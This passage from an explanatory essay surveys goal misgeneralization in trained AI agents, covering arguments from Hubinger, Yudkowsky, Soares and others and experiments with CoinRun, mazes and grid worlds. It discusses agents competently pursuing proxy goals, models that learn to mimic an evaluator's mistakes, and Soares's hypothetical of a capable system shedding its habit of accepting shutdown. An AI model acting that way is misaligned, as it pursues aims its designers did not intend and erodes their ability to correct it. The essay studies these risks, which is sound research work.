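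Hägele and colleagues' reassurance does not cover the danger that designers may train a badly chosen goal into a system by mistake. They also do not claim that breakdown does no damage. In their example of an accident, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Simple rules that keep working

The most serious objection to this case is that simple rules are often the ones that keep working after a shift. Suppose a shift disturbs each cue independently with probability s, and a rule fails if any of its m cues is disturbed. The rule then survives with probability (1 − s)^m. If s is 0.1, a rule that uses one cue survives 90 per cent of the time, and a rule that uses twenty survives 12 per cent of the time. This is the chain-of-steps formula with cues in place of steps, and here it gives a reason to doubt that simple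 rules will break down.

"Go right" uses very few cues, and it works in new layouts and wherever the coin is. A rule for finding the coin needs at least the coin's appearance and position. So if training favours rules that use few cues, one might expect the wrong rule to outlast the right one. In simulations by Höfer and colleagues, the gaze rule tolerated air resistance, which supports the general point.

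*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* applies a similar idea to neural networks in general. It argues that training's bias towards simplicity makes "acting smart" likely to carry over to new situations, but doesn't help "acting aligned with human values" as much. It also argues that the main obstacle isn't the system becoming confused about what its supervisors want. The essay has no experiment behind it, but it describes the combination that the shared-failure argument rules out, in which capability carries over and alignment doesn't.

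Belrose and Pope also cite evidence against breakdown. John Miller and colleagues found that a model's performance in training predicts its performance on test data very well across many tasks, even when the test data look fairly different. Belrose and Pope are optimistic because they expect learned patterns to hold up, whereas Sohl-Dickstein is less worried about a takeover because he expects behaviour to become less consistent, so the two arguments can't simply be combined.

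Defenders of the breakdown view could answer that serious harm takes more than one simple rule. An agent that only runs to the right endangers nobody. A system that could do great damage might need hundreds of separate skills, some of them in situations that training didn't cover. With hundreds of cues, the probability (1 − s)^m becomes tiny.

This answer works well for Grace's reflex machine, in which each situation has its own entry, but less well when a few general rules cover many situations. For example, CoinRun agents that had practised on enough levels didn't need a new rule for each new layout.

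Training diversity may therefore matter more than simplicity. Varied layouts made the CoinRun agent's running and jumping robust, but nothing in its training tested what it was running towards.

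## The case that skills survive and serve the wrong goal

The CoinRun agent's running and jumping had to work in every layout, while its target only had to lead to the right-hand end. People who worry about goal misgeneralization expect ordinary training to leave the same gap in much more capable systems. Their argument goes like this:

1. Varied training rewards general skills, because memorised routines fail whenever the situation changes.
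2. Training settles what a system aims for only where the training situations make one aim score better than another. Several goals can fit equally well.
3. Among goals that fit equally well, the system acquires whichever is easiest to learn, and this is often a proxy.
4. After a shift that separates the proxy from the intended goal, the general skills still work.
5. Nothing in the new situation corrects the goal, so the system uses its skills to pursue the proxy.

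This argument requires only that training tested the skills more thoroughly than the goal, whereas the argument for harmless breakdown requires skills and goals to consist of different kinds of rule. Langosco and colleagues list varied training and a proxy for the intended goal as necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization, and think that real tasks nearly always meet both. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which goals are easy to learn and what corrects a wrong one.

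### Goals that training can't tell apart

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, worked out much of this argument before anyone had demonstrated it in an experiment. They focused on mesa-optimisers, their term for trained systems that search through possible actions or plans for the ones that score best on some internal objective. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because only its designer did any searching.

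In the simplest example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red, so it may learn to head for red things rather than doors.

Painting some of the training doors blue would solve that problem. Another of their examples is harder to fix. Pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which always lights ten seconds later. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp. But a system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can, so training does not favor either. Training data can therefore contain enough information to identify the intended goal and still fail to select for it.

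Hubinger and colleagues express this with two nested maximisations. Let θ stand for the network's adjustable numbers:

chosen θ = the θ that maximises the average of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the policy that maximises O_mesa, the objective inside the network with numbers θ

The training objective, O_base, scores only the policy π_θ. The inner objective, O_mesa, affects the score only through that policy, so two inner objectives that produce the same behavior in training get the same score, even if they would produce different behavior in other situations.

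Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including those its developers can't check. They call a training environment ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if the two have the same optimal policies in every training situation. Ũ "substantially diverges" from U if, in some possible situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U.

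The lemma is about a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a Ũ that diverges substantially from it, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new situations.

Their example is a model trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If the training code is easy and the engineer labels all of it correctly, the goals "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" produce the same answers. Later the model sees code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer would misjudge 30 of 100 snippets, a model that predicts the engineer perfectly gets those 30 wrong, even if it could have found the faults.

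Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse. If the engineer mislabels 1 per cent of the training code in a predictable way, a model that predicts the engineer's labels scores 100 per cent, while one that labels all the code correctly scores 99 per cent. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every agent that performs optimally under any shift learns to simulate the evaluator. This is specification gaming in the sense used so far, because the feedback rewards the wrong answer.

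### Why the easier goal is often a proxy

Shah and colleagues say that when several policies fit the training data, the one a system learns depends on chance, such as the network's random starting numbers, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why this bias may favour proxies. A proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal does, and it may be denser, meaning it comes up more often. In CoinRun, for instance, the agent touches a coin at most once per level, but it can move right at almost every step.

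Hubinger and colleagues add that a proxy saves computation. Avoiding pain helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but humans avoid it without having to work out why. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

They also point out that training improves a network in small steps, and a new component helps only if the components it depends on already exist. A system needs to know how its actions affect a proxy to pursue it, and to pursue the intended goal by way of the proxy, it also needs to know how the proxy affects the goal. Pursuing the proxy itself is therefore likely to become useful earlier.

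Because of these savings, a proxy could win even when it fits the training reward slightly worse than the intended goal. Suppose designers place the coin at random in a share f of the training levels, and an agent that ignores coins bumps into such a coin with probability b. Its average reward per level is

10 × (1 − f × (1 − b))

If f is 2 per cent and b is a half, the average is 9.9 points out of 10, so an agent gains only 0.1 points per level by looking for coins. It might lose more than that at first if the extra work makes its jumps less reliable. An agent can therefore learn a wrong goal without the strict ambiguity in the lemma, though over a long training run even a small advantage may correct it.

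These reasons are plausible, but none is a measurement. Hubinger and colleagues write that no complete theory explains when a learned objective will differ from the training objective. They also argue that wrong goals are likely because so many of them fit the data, but the addition example from Belrose and Pope shows why counting them proves little. Proxies are also not always simpler than the intended goal. For a language model trained on a lot of text about human wishes, "do what this person wants" may be easier to represent than any proxy, so the simplicity argument could favour the intended goal there.

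### What corrects a false belief

The fifth step of the argument depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this difference in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. The list comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment.

Yudkowsky writes that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its wrong predictions. If it expects to clear a pit and doesn't, the fall is evidence that it misjudged the jump. Questions about what the environment is like have one answer, or a small group of answers, and many different tasks push a learner towards it. A goal that fits the training cases but is wrong elsewhere produces no such evidence. The agent that runs past a coin still reaches the end of the level, just as it would if reaching the end were the right goal.

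Yudkowsky also thinks that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that this explains how brains that evolved on Earth could get people to the Moon. He sees no comparably simple core for sharing a designer's goals. He concludes that once capabilities start to generalise far, they will generalise further than alignment.

His colleague Nate Soares makes the same prediction in *A central AI alignment problem*, and calls the predicted moment the "sharp left turn". He compares good capabilities to an attractor well, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from any side. This leaves open what the system is trying to achieve, and in his view nothing comparable pulls that goal towards the designers' preferences.

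Soares illustrates this with a fictional company that trains a system in video games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and not to strip-mine in *Minecraft*. The training goes well, but the system's abilities later extend far beyond it. The habit of not dismissing bad possibilities as unlikely carries over, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but the habit of accepting shutdown doesn't, because being shut down gets in the way of nearly any goal. So Soares expects growing competence to wear away the good habits as well as leave a wrong goal uncorrected.

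A commenter on the essay doubts that accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of a goal have to develop together, and suggests that a system could become very good at science well before it became single-minded. The two abilities may have a common structure, but matter and energy are equivalent too, and engineers who can release huge amounts of energy still can't turn it into a human-sized pile of matter.

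The asymmetry has some formal support. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent that performs well under every shift must have learned how causes and effects are connected in its environment. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so we can infer a lot from strong performance about what the agent has learned of the world, but nothing about whether its goal is the intended one.

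But the asymmetry holds in fewer cases than the slogan about reality suggests, because a system also loses no reward for a false belief that never mattered in training. The catching rule in *Paradoxical pop-ups* works for balls that follow a parabola, so easy childhood catches never expose its fault. After a shift, the outcome depends on whether the system keeps checking its predictions.

| Error that had no effect in training | Reward in training | After a shift, if the policy stays fixed | After a shift, if the system keeps checking its predictions |
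|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Unaffected | Stays | Failed predictions expose it |
| Wrong goal | Unaffected | Stays | Stays, unless people step in |

The CoinRun agent's policy didn't change during the tests, so its skills survived only because its training had been varied. Yudkowsky's argument is relevant to systems that keep learning or reasoning about their mistakes. Even in those systems, a visible signal may not be enough to correct a goal. DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent could observe its penalties but kept following the wrong leader.

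### Animals whose rules misfire

When an animal's environment changes rapidly, a simple rule it follows can fail even though its skills remain intact. A cue that used to lead it to a good choice now leads it to a bad one, although better options are available. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap.

Sea-turtle hatchlings are a well-known example. They usually emerge at night and crawl towards the lower, brighter horizon, which on a dark natural beach is the one over the sea. Where hotels and street lamps shine behind the beach, the brighter side may be inland. Hatchlings then crawl away from the water, and many die of exhaustion or are eaten or run over. They crawl as well as ever, and on a dark beach the same behaviour would have taken them to the sea.

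Artificial light can also make some hatchlings wander or circle without settling on a direction. Biologists call this disorientation and distinguish it from misorientation, which is steady movement the wrong way. Both kinds of error can occur in the same species on the same kind of beach. The distinction is close to the one between capability failure and goal misgeneralization.

Sea turtle hatchlings that crawl towards lamps don't show that animals flexibly pursue wrong goals. The rule "crawl towards the light" predicts their behaviour about as well as any goal does, and they don't work out new ways of reaching a lamp. Pessimists about AI therefore rely mostly on the example of humans.

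### Humans and natural selection

Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, including through its relatives, and biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. Humans generally care about food, sex, company and avoiding pain, not about how common their genes are. In their ancestors' surroundings, getting these things went together with leaving descendants. Now that humans understand how reproduction works, many use contraception.

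Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example of a training process that produces a planner with its own goals. They say that plants mostly follow heuristics that evolution selected, while humans also search for ways to get what they want, so humans can do things no ancestor did, such as building computers.

Yudkowsky also argues that humans stayed roughly in line with genetic fitness even after they took up farming, and diverged from it late and quickly, when technology gave them options their ancestors never had. If AI systems follow the same pattern, good behaviour at modest levels of ability would be poor evidence of how they will behave when they are more capable. He regards humans as the only observed case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence.

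Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious, calling the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that any successful way of aligning AI will use some difference between training and evolution, so someone who cites humans as a precedent without examining those differences can't tell promising proposals from hopeless ones. AI developers, for instance, can choose the training situations and look inside the network, which natural selection can't do.

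Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy between evolution and AI training. As he describes it, the usual argument is that evolution built a much faster learning process inside humans, and AI training will likewise produce something that gains abilities far faster than training can add them.

The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes summarises Pope's objection in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute. Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass ideas on to one another at a far higher rate. Language models already absorb ideas at a high rate, so he sees no reason to expect AI to make the same jump.

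Byrnes replies that progress also requires picking out the ideas that work and continuing to build on them. In early 2025 he thought no public AI model did this to any significant degree without help, though that may have changed. An AI system that could do it would keep producing options nobody had foreseen, and so would create its own distribution shifts.

Pope's objection mostly concerns how suddenly abilities grow. Even if he's right, a system whose abilities grow gradually could still learn a proxy, as the CoinRun agent did without any sudden jump. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that fails this way without a leap in intelligence. Its goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans floors well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

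Byrnes also finds evolution a poor model of AI training, for a different reason. He thinks the genome corresponds to the code that defines a learning algorithm, and a person's lifetime to the training run. He therefore imagines a designer, Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a learning brain and some drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa, and finds that they behave much as she hoped. When she returns in 2025, she finds people eating ice cream, playing video games and taking drugs that suppress the appetite she designed. She never made humans want genetic fitness itself, and this mattered more as they changed their surroundings.

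Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace draw a more cheerful conclusion from the human case. In Byrnes's summary, they point out that humans haven't died out. Birth rates in most countries are below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep the population steady, but most people still want children. On this view, the proxies still track reproduction, though less closely than before, and Ev should be fairly satisfied.

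Byrnes answers that Ev's satisfaction depends on exactly what she wanted. If humans one day replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might regard this as success or as total failure, and she would have built the same humans either way. This is the underdetermination argument again, applied to the designer. It shows that Ev would be surprised, but not that things would go badly for her.

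### Whether values generalise further than skills

Some people expect the opposite, that good values carry over to new situations more easily than abilities do. Byrnes attributes this view to Pope and to Beren Millidge, who wrote the 2024 essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he has no idea how to make but is firmly against making. A model that learns human preferences could similarly learn to judge plans that neither it nor anybody else could yet carry out, and it could ask when in doubt.

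A commenter on Byrnes's review adds that AI training conveys far more detail about values than evolution did. Evolution gave humans a few crude drives, while language models have probably learned from court judgments, thousands of philosophy books and millions of personal stories in which people describe what they felt and how others reacted. This is a good reason to doubt that we can learn much about language models from hunger and contraception.

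Soares anticipated this objection. A language model's ability to answer moral questions as well as other questions doesn't reassure him, because its answers show what it knows rather than what it will act on. He writes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to expect a more intelligent chimpanzee to give up its hunger once it understands genetic fitness.

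The lamp example partly supports him. A system can have the information that identifies the intended goal and still pursue something else. But understanding human preferences does remove one obstacle, because a system that already represents the intended goal only has to learn to act on it. In the code example, a capable model would represent both what is true and what the engineer would say, and the outcome depends on which of them training connects to its answers.

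Byrnes thinks the two sides are mostly picturing different systems. If people check and give feedback on each new idea an AI system has, its values never have to carry over very far on their own. If the system keeps inventing new options without supervision, its motivation has to stay intact through one unfamiliar situation after another. He leans towards pessimism, though he adds "who knows".

### From possible to likely

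The formal argument establishes less than its title suggests. The lemma from Friedl and colleagues assumes a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the conclusion that it may produce one with the wrong goal follows almost immediately. Real learning algorithms strongly favour some of these agents over others. An algorithm that strongly favoured intended goals would fall outside the lemma, as would one that always chose proxy goals, in which case the lemma would understate the problem. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires optimal performance for the wrong objective, which no real agent achieves in a complicated environment.

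The lemma does imply that if two goals lead to the same best behaviour in every training situation, good behaviour in those situations is not evidence for one over the other. To tell the goals apart, developers would have to vary the situations, look inside the system or know something about its inductive bias.

Langosco and colleagues also caution that their two conditions are "by no means sufficient". Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system which searches for good actions will have a coherent objective, and say that this assumption needs further study. A system with several half-formed goals might instead switch between them after a shift, which would be closer to breakdown than to the steady pursuit of a proxy.

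The strongest predictions are the hardest to check in advance. Soares expects the failure only after a large leap in ability. He doesn't count good behaviour before the leap as much evidence against his view, and he admits that current sceptics will probably remain unconvinced until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So far, the ordinary successes and failures of present systems give the prediction little support.

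The more modest claim, that a system may learn a proxy because it is easier to learn than the intended goal, doesn't have this problem. Researchers can train an agent in an environment where two goals earn the same reward, then test it where the goals call for different behavior and count how often it follows each.

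## What the game and maze experiments found

Langosco and colleagues ran tests of this kind in four settings from Procgen, a collection of simple video games whose levels are generated by a program, so every agent practised on very varied layouts. A standard training run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. The researchers then changed what the agent had to reach, or how many such things there were, and tested it without further training. Agents behaved consistently across training runs that started from different random numbers.

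### A direction or a place

In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a moved coin could be pursuing either of two proxy goals, reaching the tall wall that stood beside every training coin or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached such a wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The true rate of this behaviour is therefore very likely above 97 per cent.

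Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In this network, the critic had learned something different from the actor. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from various stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, yet the agent kept going.

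The actor had learned to move in one direction and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin. One likely reason for the difference is that every training level ended at the wall, so the actor never had to learn to stop there. Anyone who used the critic's estimates to predict where the agent would go would have expected it to stay at the wall, which it never did.

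This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent still gets past obstacles competently. But the wall test doesn't show that the agent plans ahead, since a rule such as "keep moving right and avoid whatever would kill you" would produce the same result.

### Whether the agent ignores the coin

It is less certain that the agent ignores the coin completely. Even an agent that ignores coins touches some of them because they lie in its way, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, which suggests that visible coins attracted it slightly. However, making the coins invisible hardly changed the reward of the agent that Shah and colleagues had trained.

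Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels in which the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. For comparison, they wrote a simple policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. That policy collected the coin in 55.50 per cent.

With so many levels, chance would produce a difference of only about 0.3 percentage points, so the 3.63-point gap is real. But it doesn't show that the agent is pursuing coins, because the scripted policy is also worse at staying alive. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the whole gap. They also show a level in which the agent passes the coin and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin still in view behind the agent.

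The invisible-coin test in the replication is the cleaner comparison because the same agent plays both kinds of level and only the coin's visibility changes. But Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, so their agent may have differed from the original. One agent may have been slightly attracted to coins and the other not at all, but the coin had little influence on where either agent went.

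### Corners, colours and keys

In the maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese in a random place, but Langosco and colleagues always put it in the upper right corner during training. When they then placed it randomly, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. This is the same failure as in CoinRun, with a location as the proxy.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, forcing a choice between the right colour and the right shape. In 102 cases, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

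The training reward fits "reach yellow things" and "reach diagonal lines" equally well, so choosing the gem counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines.

The fourth game has keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, an agent can open at most 5 chests, and each additional key would let it open one more. With 10 keys and 5 chests, it can still open only 5, so half the keys are useless.

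The researchers made that switch for the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen instead of opening the remaining chests. When the agent went after useless keys, it was competently pursuing a proxy. Trying to reach the pictures is closer to a breakdown, although the same attraction to keys probably causes both.

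### When success changes the situation

An agent can also create the distribution shift itself. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which the agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever one of five monsters catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, and if a monster hits an agent that has one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

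One group of agents trained in rounds of only 25 steps. Monsters were nearly always present in these short rounds, so the agents focused on collecting shields. In rounds of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and after that shields were useless. The agents trained on short rounds kept collecting them anyway, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step rounds.

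The agents did not collect shields as single-mindedly as they could have, and their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. Training had given them information they could have used to identify the intended goal, since apples had always earned points and shields never had.

In another of their grid worlds, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees standing out of a maximum of 10, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

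r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln 11)

The chance of a new tree appearing at each step is about 0.29 with nine trees, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that chops the last tree therefore has to wait a million steps, on average, for the next one.

At first the agent chopped trees so badly that any improvement brought more reward. What it was learning could be described equally well as chopping sustainably or chopping as fast as possible. As it became skilled, it cleared the trees from most of the 256 copies of the world it was learning in, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees were left, and the worlds then usually held between six and nine.

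The agent kept learning throughout, and the loss of reward eventually corrected its behaviour. This worked only because the damage was reversible. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cleared all the trees and never recovered. One could also dispute the classification, because Shah and colleagues require that a system could quickly learn to achieve the intended goal, and this agent learned it slowly.

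The researchers found rather than built the agent that followed a misleading partner. Its partner sometimes disappeared partway through a training round, so the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres. It also received a training signal for predicting where its partner was, but no reward for following the partner. That signal may have encouraged the agent to rely on its partner. In tests with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent scored far worse than a policy that acted at random.

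### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young tested a much larger range of training histories. Each of their agents learned to reach an object in small, randomly generated mazes. There were 12 possible objects: a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring, each in red, blue or black. They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, with one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 copies in addition to the 12 original agents, for a total of 108.

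Each agent then entered mazes that contained two objects, a situation it had never encountered. The test objects included a new colour and two new shapes. There were 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 rounds with every pair. Training had not specified which object the agent should prefer, so it could have behaved erratically.

The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs of objects and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure averages over a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects, and leaves out pairs where the agent had no clear preference. The result shows that the agents chose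 consistently, but not that anyone could have predicted their choices from their training, because the scores come from each agent's own behaviour.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result. Brown and Young attribute this to convolutional networks, a common type of image-processing network, but the agent that chose the gem had one too, so that can't be the whole explanation. The particular features also matter. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

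To predict preferences from training alone, the researchers fitted a single model with 57 adjustable numbers to all the agents. The model includes a similarity score for every pair of features. The similarity between two objects is the sum of the four scores between the colour and shape of one and the colour and shape of the other. For an agent trained on red crosses, a blue cross has a similarity of 7.9 to the goal and a red ring has 3.1, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer the object with the matching shape. For an agent trained on red diamonds, a blue diamond has 3.6 and a red ring has 4.1, so the model narrowly favours the object with the matching colour.

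The model also explains why early goals persist. In its simplified form, it assumes that training on a goal G raises that goal's value to 1.43 and changes the value of every other object X in proportion to its similarity to G:

new value of X = old value of X + (1.43 − old value of G) × similarity(X, G) / similarity(G, G)

Suppose that an agent starts with all values at zero and trains first on red crosses, then on red diamonds. The fitted similarities give these values:

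| Object | After red crosses | After red diamonds as well |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.86 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Blue diamond | −0.12 | 0.30 |

The second stage never rewards crosses, yet the model predicts that the agent still prefers a red cross to a red diamond, and a blue cross to a blue diamond. The red diamond already has some value when the second stage begins, because it is red. Its value has less room to rise, so the agent learns to value diamonds less than it would have if it had started with them.

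These predictions come from a simplified model, but the measurements show the same pattern. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and agents that already preferred a shared feature learned less about the new one. A version of the model that considered only the last goal predicted the agents' choices clearly worse than the full model, but a version that ignored the order of the two goals did almost as well. Which goals an agent trained on therefore matters more than the order.

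The study covers one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and each agent had a single training run. It also left the mazes and controls as they were in training, so there was no particular reason for the agents' ability to navigate to fail.

### Agents that broke down

In the other experiments where agents competently pursued a proxy, the shift also left the cues they relied on intact. Swapping a line for a gem or adding keys doesn't change how walls look or what the controls do, whereas the upside-down view that stopped the sphere-visiting agent disturbed the cues it used to move around. Whether an agent breaks down or pursues the wrong goal seems to depend mainly on whether the shift affects the cues behind its skills.

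Simply moving the coin can make a trained agent break down or pursue the wrong goal, depending on the level. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the coin lies near some monsters. The agent stays on the left and never gets past them, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

Highly skilled systems can break down too. The Go program KataGo plays better than any human, but in 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opponent that regularly beat it. The opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The opponent was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. KataGo lost because it misjudged a type of position it had rarely met, not because it was pursuing another goal.

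Some erratic behaviour comes from pursuing an impossible target. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by generating a situation and then trying to reach it. Most of them accepted every target they generated, including impossible ones, and often acted erratically as a result. Several kinds of agent performed much better with a separate component that learned to reject infeasible targets. An observer would probably call the original behaviour a breakdown, although the agents were pursuing a target throughout.

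Such cases would be easier to diagnose if people could read the policy. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, describes a way to train policies as decision trees, which are sequences of if-then tests, and applies it to detecting goal misgeneralization. If no test in the tree uses the goal's position, a reader can tell without running an experiment that the policy won't follow the goal when it moves. Whether the agent then gets stuck or reaches the wrong place depends on the rest of the tree.

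### More varied training

When a system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation, which goal it pursues depends largely on whether its training included cases where the intended goal and the proxy called for different actions. Several teams have tried adding such cases to training.

| Setting | Added variety | Result after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin in a random place in 2% of levels | Much less running past the coin |
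| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level | Agent collects coins anywhere in the level |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Cheese anywhere in an area around the corner | Agent still favours the corner until the area is quite large |
| Monsters and shields, Shah and colleagues | Rounds of 100 steps instead of 25 | Agent behaves almost exactly like one trained on 200 steps |

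The first result is striking because ignoring the moved coins reduces an agent's average reward by only 1 per cent if it still touches half of them by accident, or 0.9 per cent if it touches 55.5 per cent, as the scripted policy did. Out of 100,000 training levels, 2,000 would have a moved coin, and the agent would miss about 900 to 1,000 of them. This small loss was enough to change what the agent learned, probably because it loses the whole reward for a level when it misses the coin, and because it had 200 million steps in which to learn from such losses.

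In the maze, a mouse that goes to the corner first loses much less reward in any one level. It still gets the cheese every time, and the learning algorithm reduces the value of a reward by 0.1 per cent for each step of delay, so ten extra steps reduce it by about 1 per cent. This could explain why the proxy survived even when it no longer fitted training perfectly.

Added variety also had a broader effect in CoinRun than in the maze. Placing coins in the last fifth of a level was enough to teach an agent to collect coins everywhere, but placing cheese in a small area around the corner didn't teach the mouse to look for cheese everywhere. It's therefore hard to predict how much variety is enough.

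It's even harder to know which features to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds some features of the world fixed, often without anyone noticing. For example, an assistant that learned to book restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic might keep booking them when its user would rather have a video call. The team that built the partner-following agent has suggested training it with a wider range of partners. This would address the known weakness but not those nobody has thought of.

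One alternative is to detect that the goal is ambiguous and ask a person which one was intended. Armstrong and colleagues describe an algorithm called ACE, which uses situations from the new levels, without any reward from them, to produce two candidate goals. In CoinRun, these corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looks at an example image for each and picks the intended goal, and the agent then trains on the new levels to pursue it.

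This raised the share of levels in which the agent got the coin from 59.13 to 71.70 per cent, though it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. An agent that pursued both candidate goals without asking anyone reached 65.42 per cent. ACE is a proprietary product of Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, so outsiders can't easily check why it succeeds or whether it would do so elsewhere.

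### Why there is no base rate

These results don't show how often trained agents pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples reveal little about its frequency. The same is true of the mazes with a fixed corner and the levels with the coin always at the end. A result of 114 out of 114 shows that the agent behaves very reliably in one constructed situation, but not how many situations would produce that behaviour.

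The choice of shift also affects which failures researchers find. To show an agent competently pursuing a proxy, a researcher has to pick a change that leaves the agent's skills intact, which excludes most breakdowns from the start. The Go result has the opposite bias because the team searched for positions in which KataGo would fail. Counting the published cases of each failure would mainly measure what researchers were looking for.

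Even the CoinRun study, which counted both kinds of failure, doesn't show how often an agent fails in each way after the same shift. Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on levels like those in training, where the coin was usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on levels where the coin had been moved.

A proper estimate would start with agents that nobody had designed to fail. Shah and colleagues suggest listing the features that stayed fixed in training, changing them one at a time, and recording what fraction of the changes leads to goal misgeneralization. Also recording breakdowns and correct behaviour would give a base rate for all three outcomes. Brown and Young come closest to this, with 108 agents and 276 object pairs, but they varied only the objects' colour and shape, and neither of two unfamiliar objects counts as the correct choice.

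## Whether goals are stored separately from skills inside a network

In an unfamiliar situation, a trained network is more likely to break down harmlessly if its goal and skills are a single bundle of reflexes, and more likely to pursue a wrong goal competently if it stores a goal separately and uses general skills to reach it.

Behaviour alone rarely shows which description is right. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on an agent's behaviour can in principle identify its goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Those assumptions are in doubt after a shift, so several teams have examined the numbers that networks compute while they act.

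In practice, a goal is separate from the skills if someone can change it inside the network, without further training, and the network then uses its existing skills to reach the new one.

### A mixture of drives

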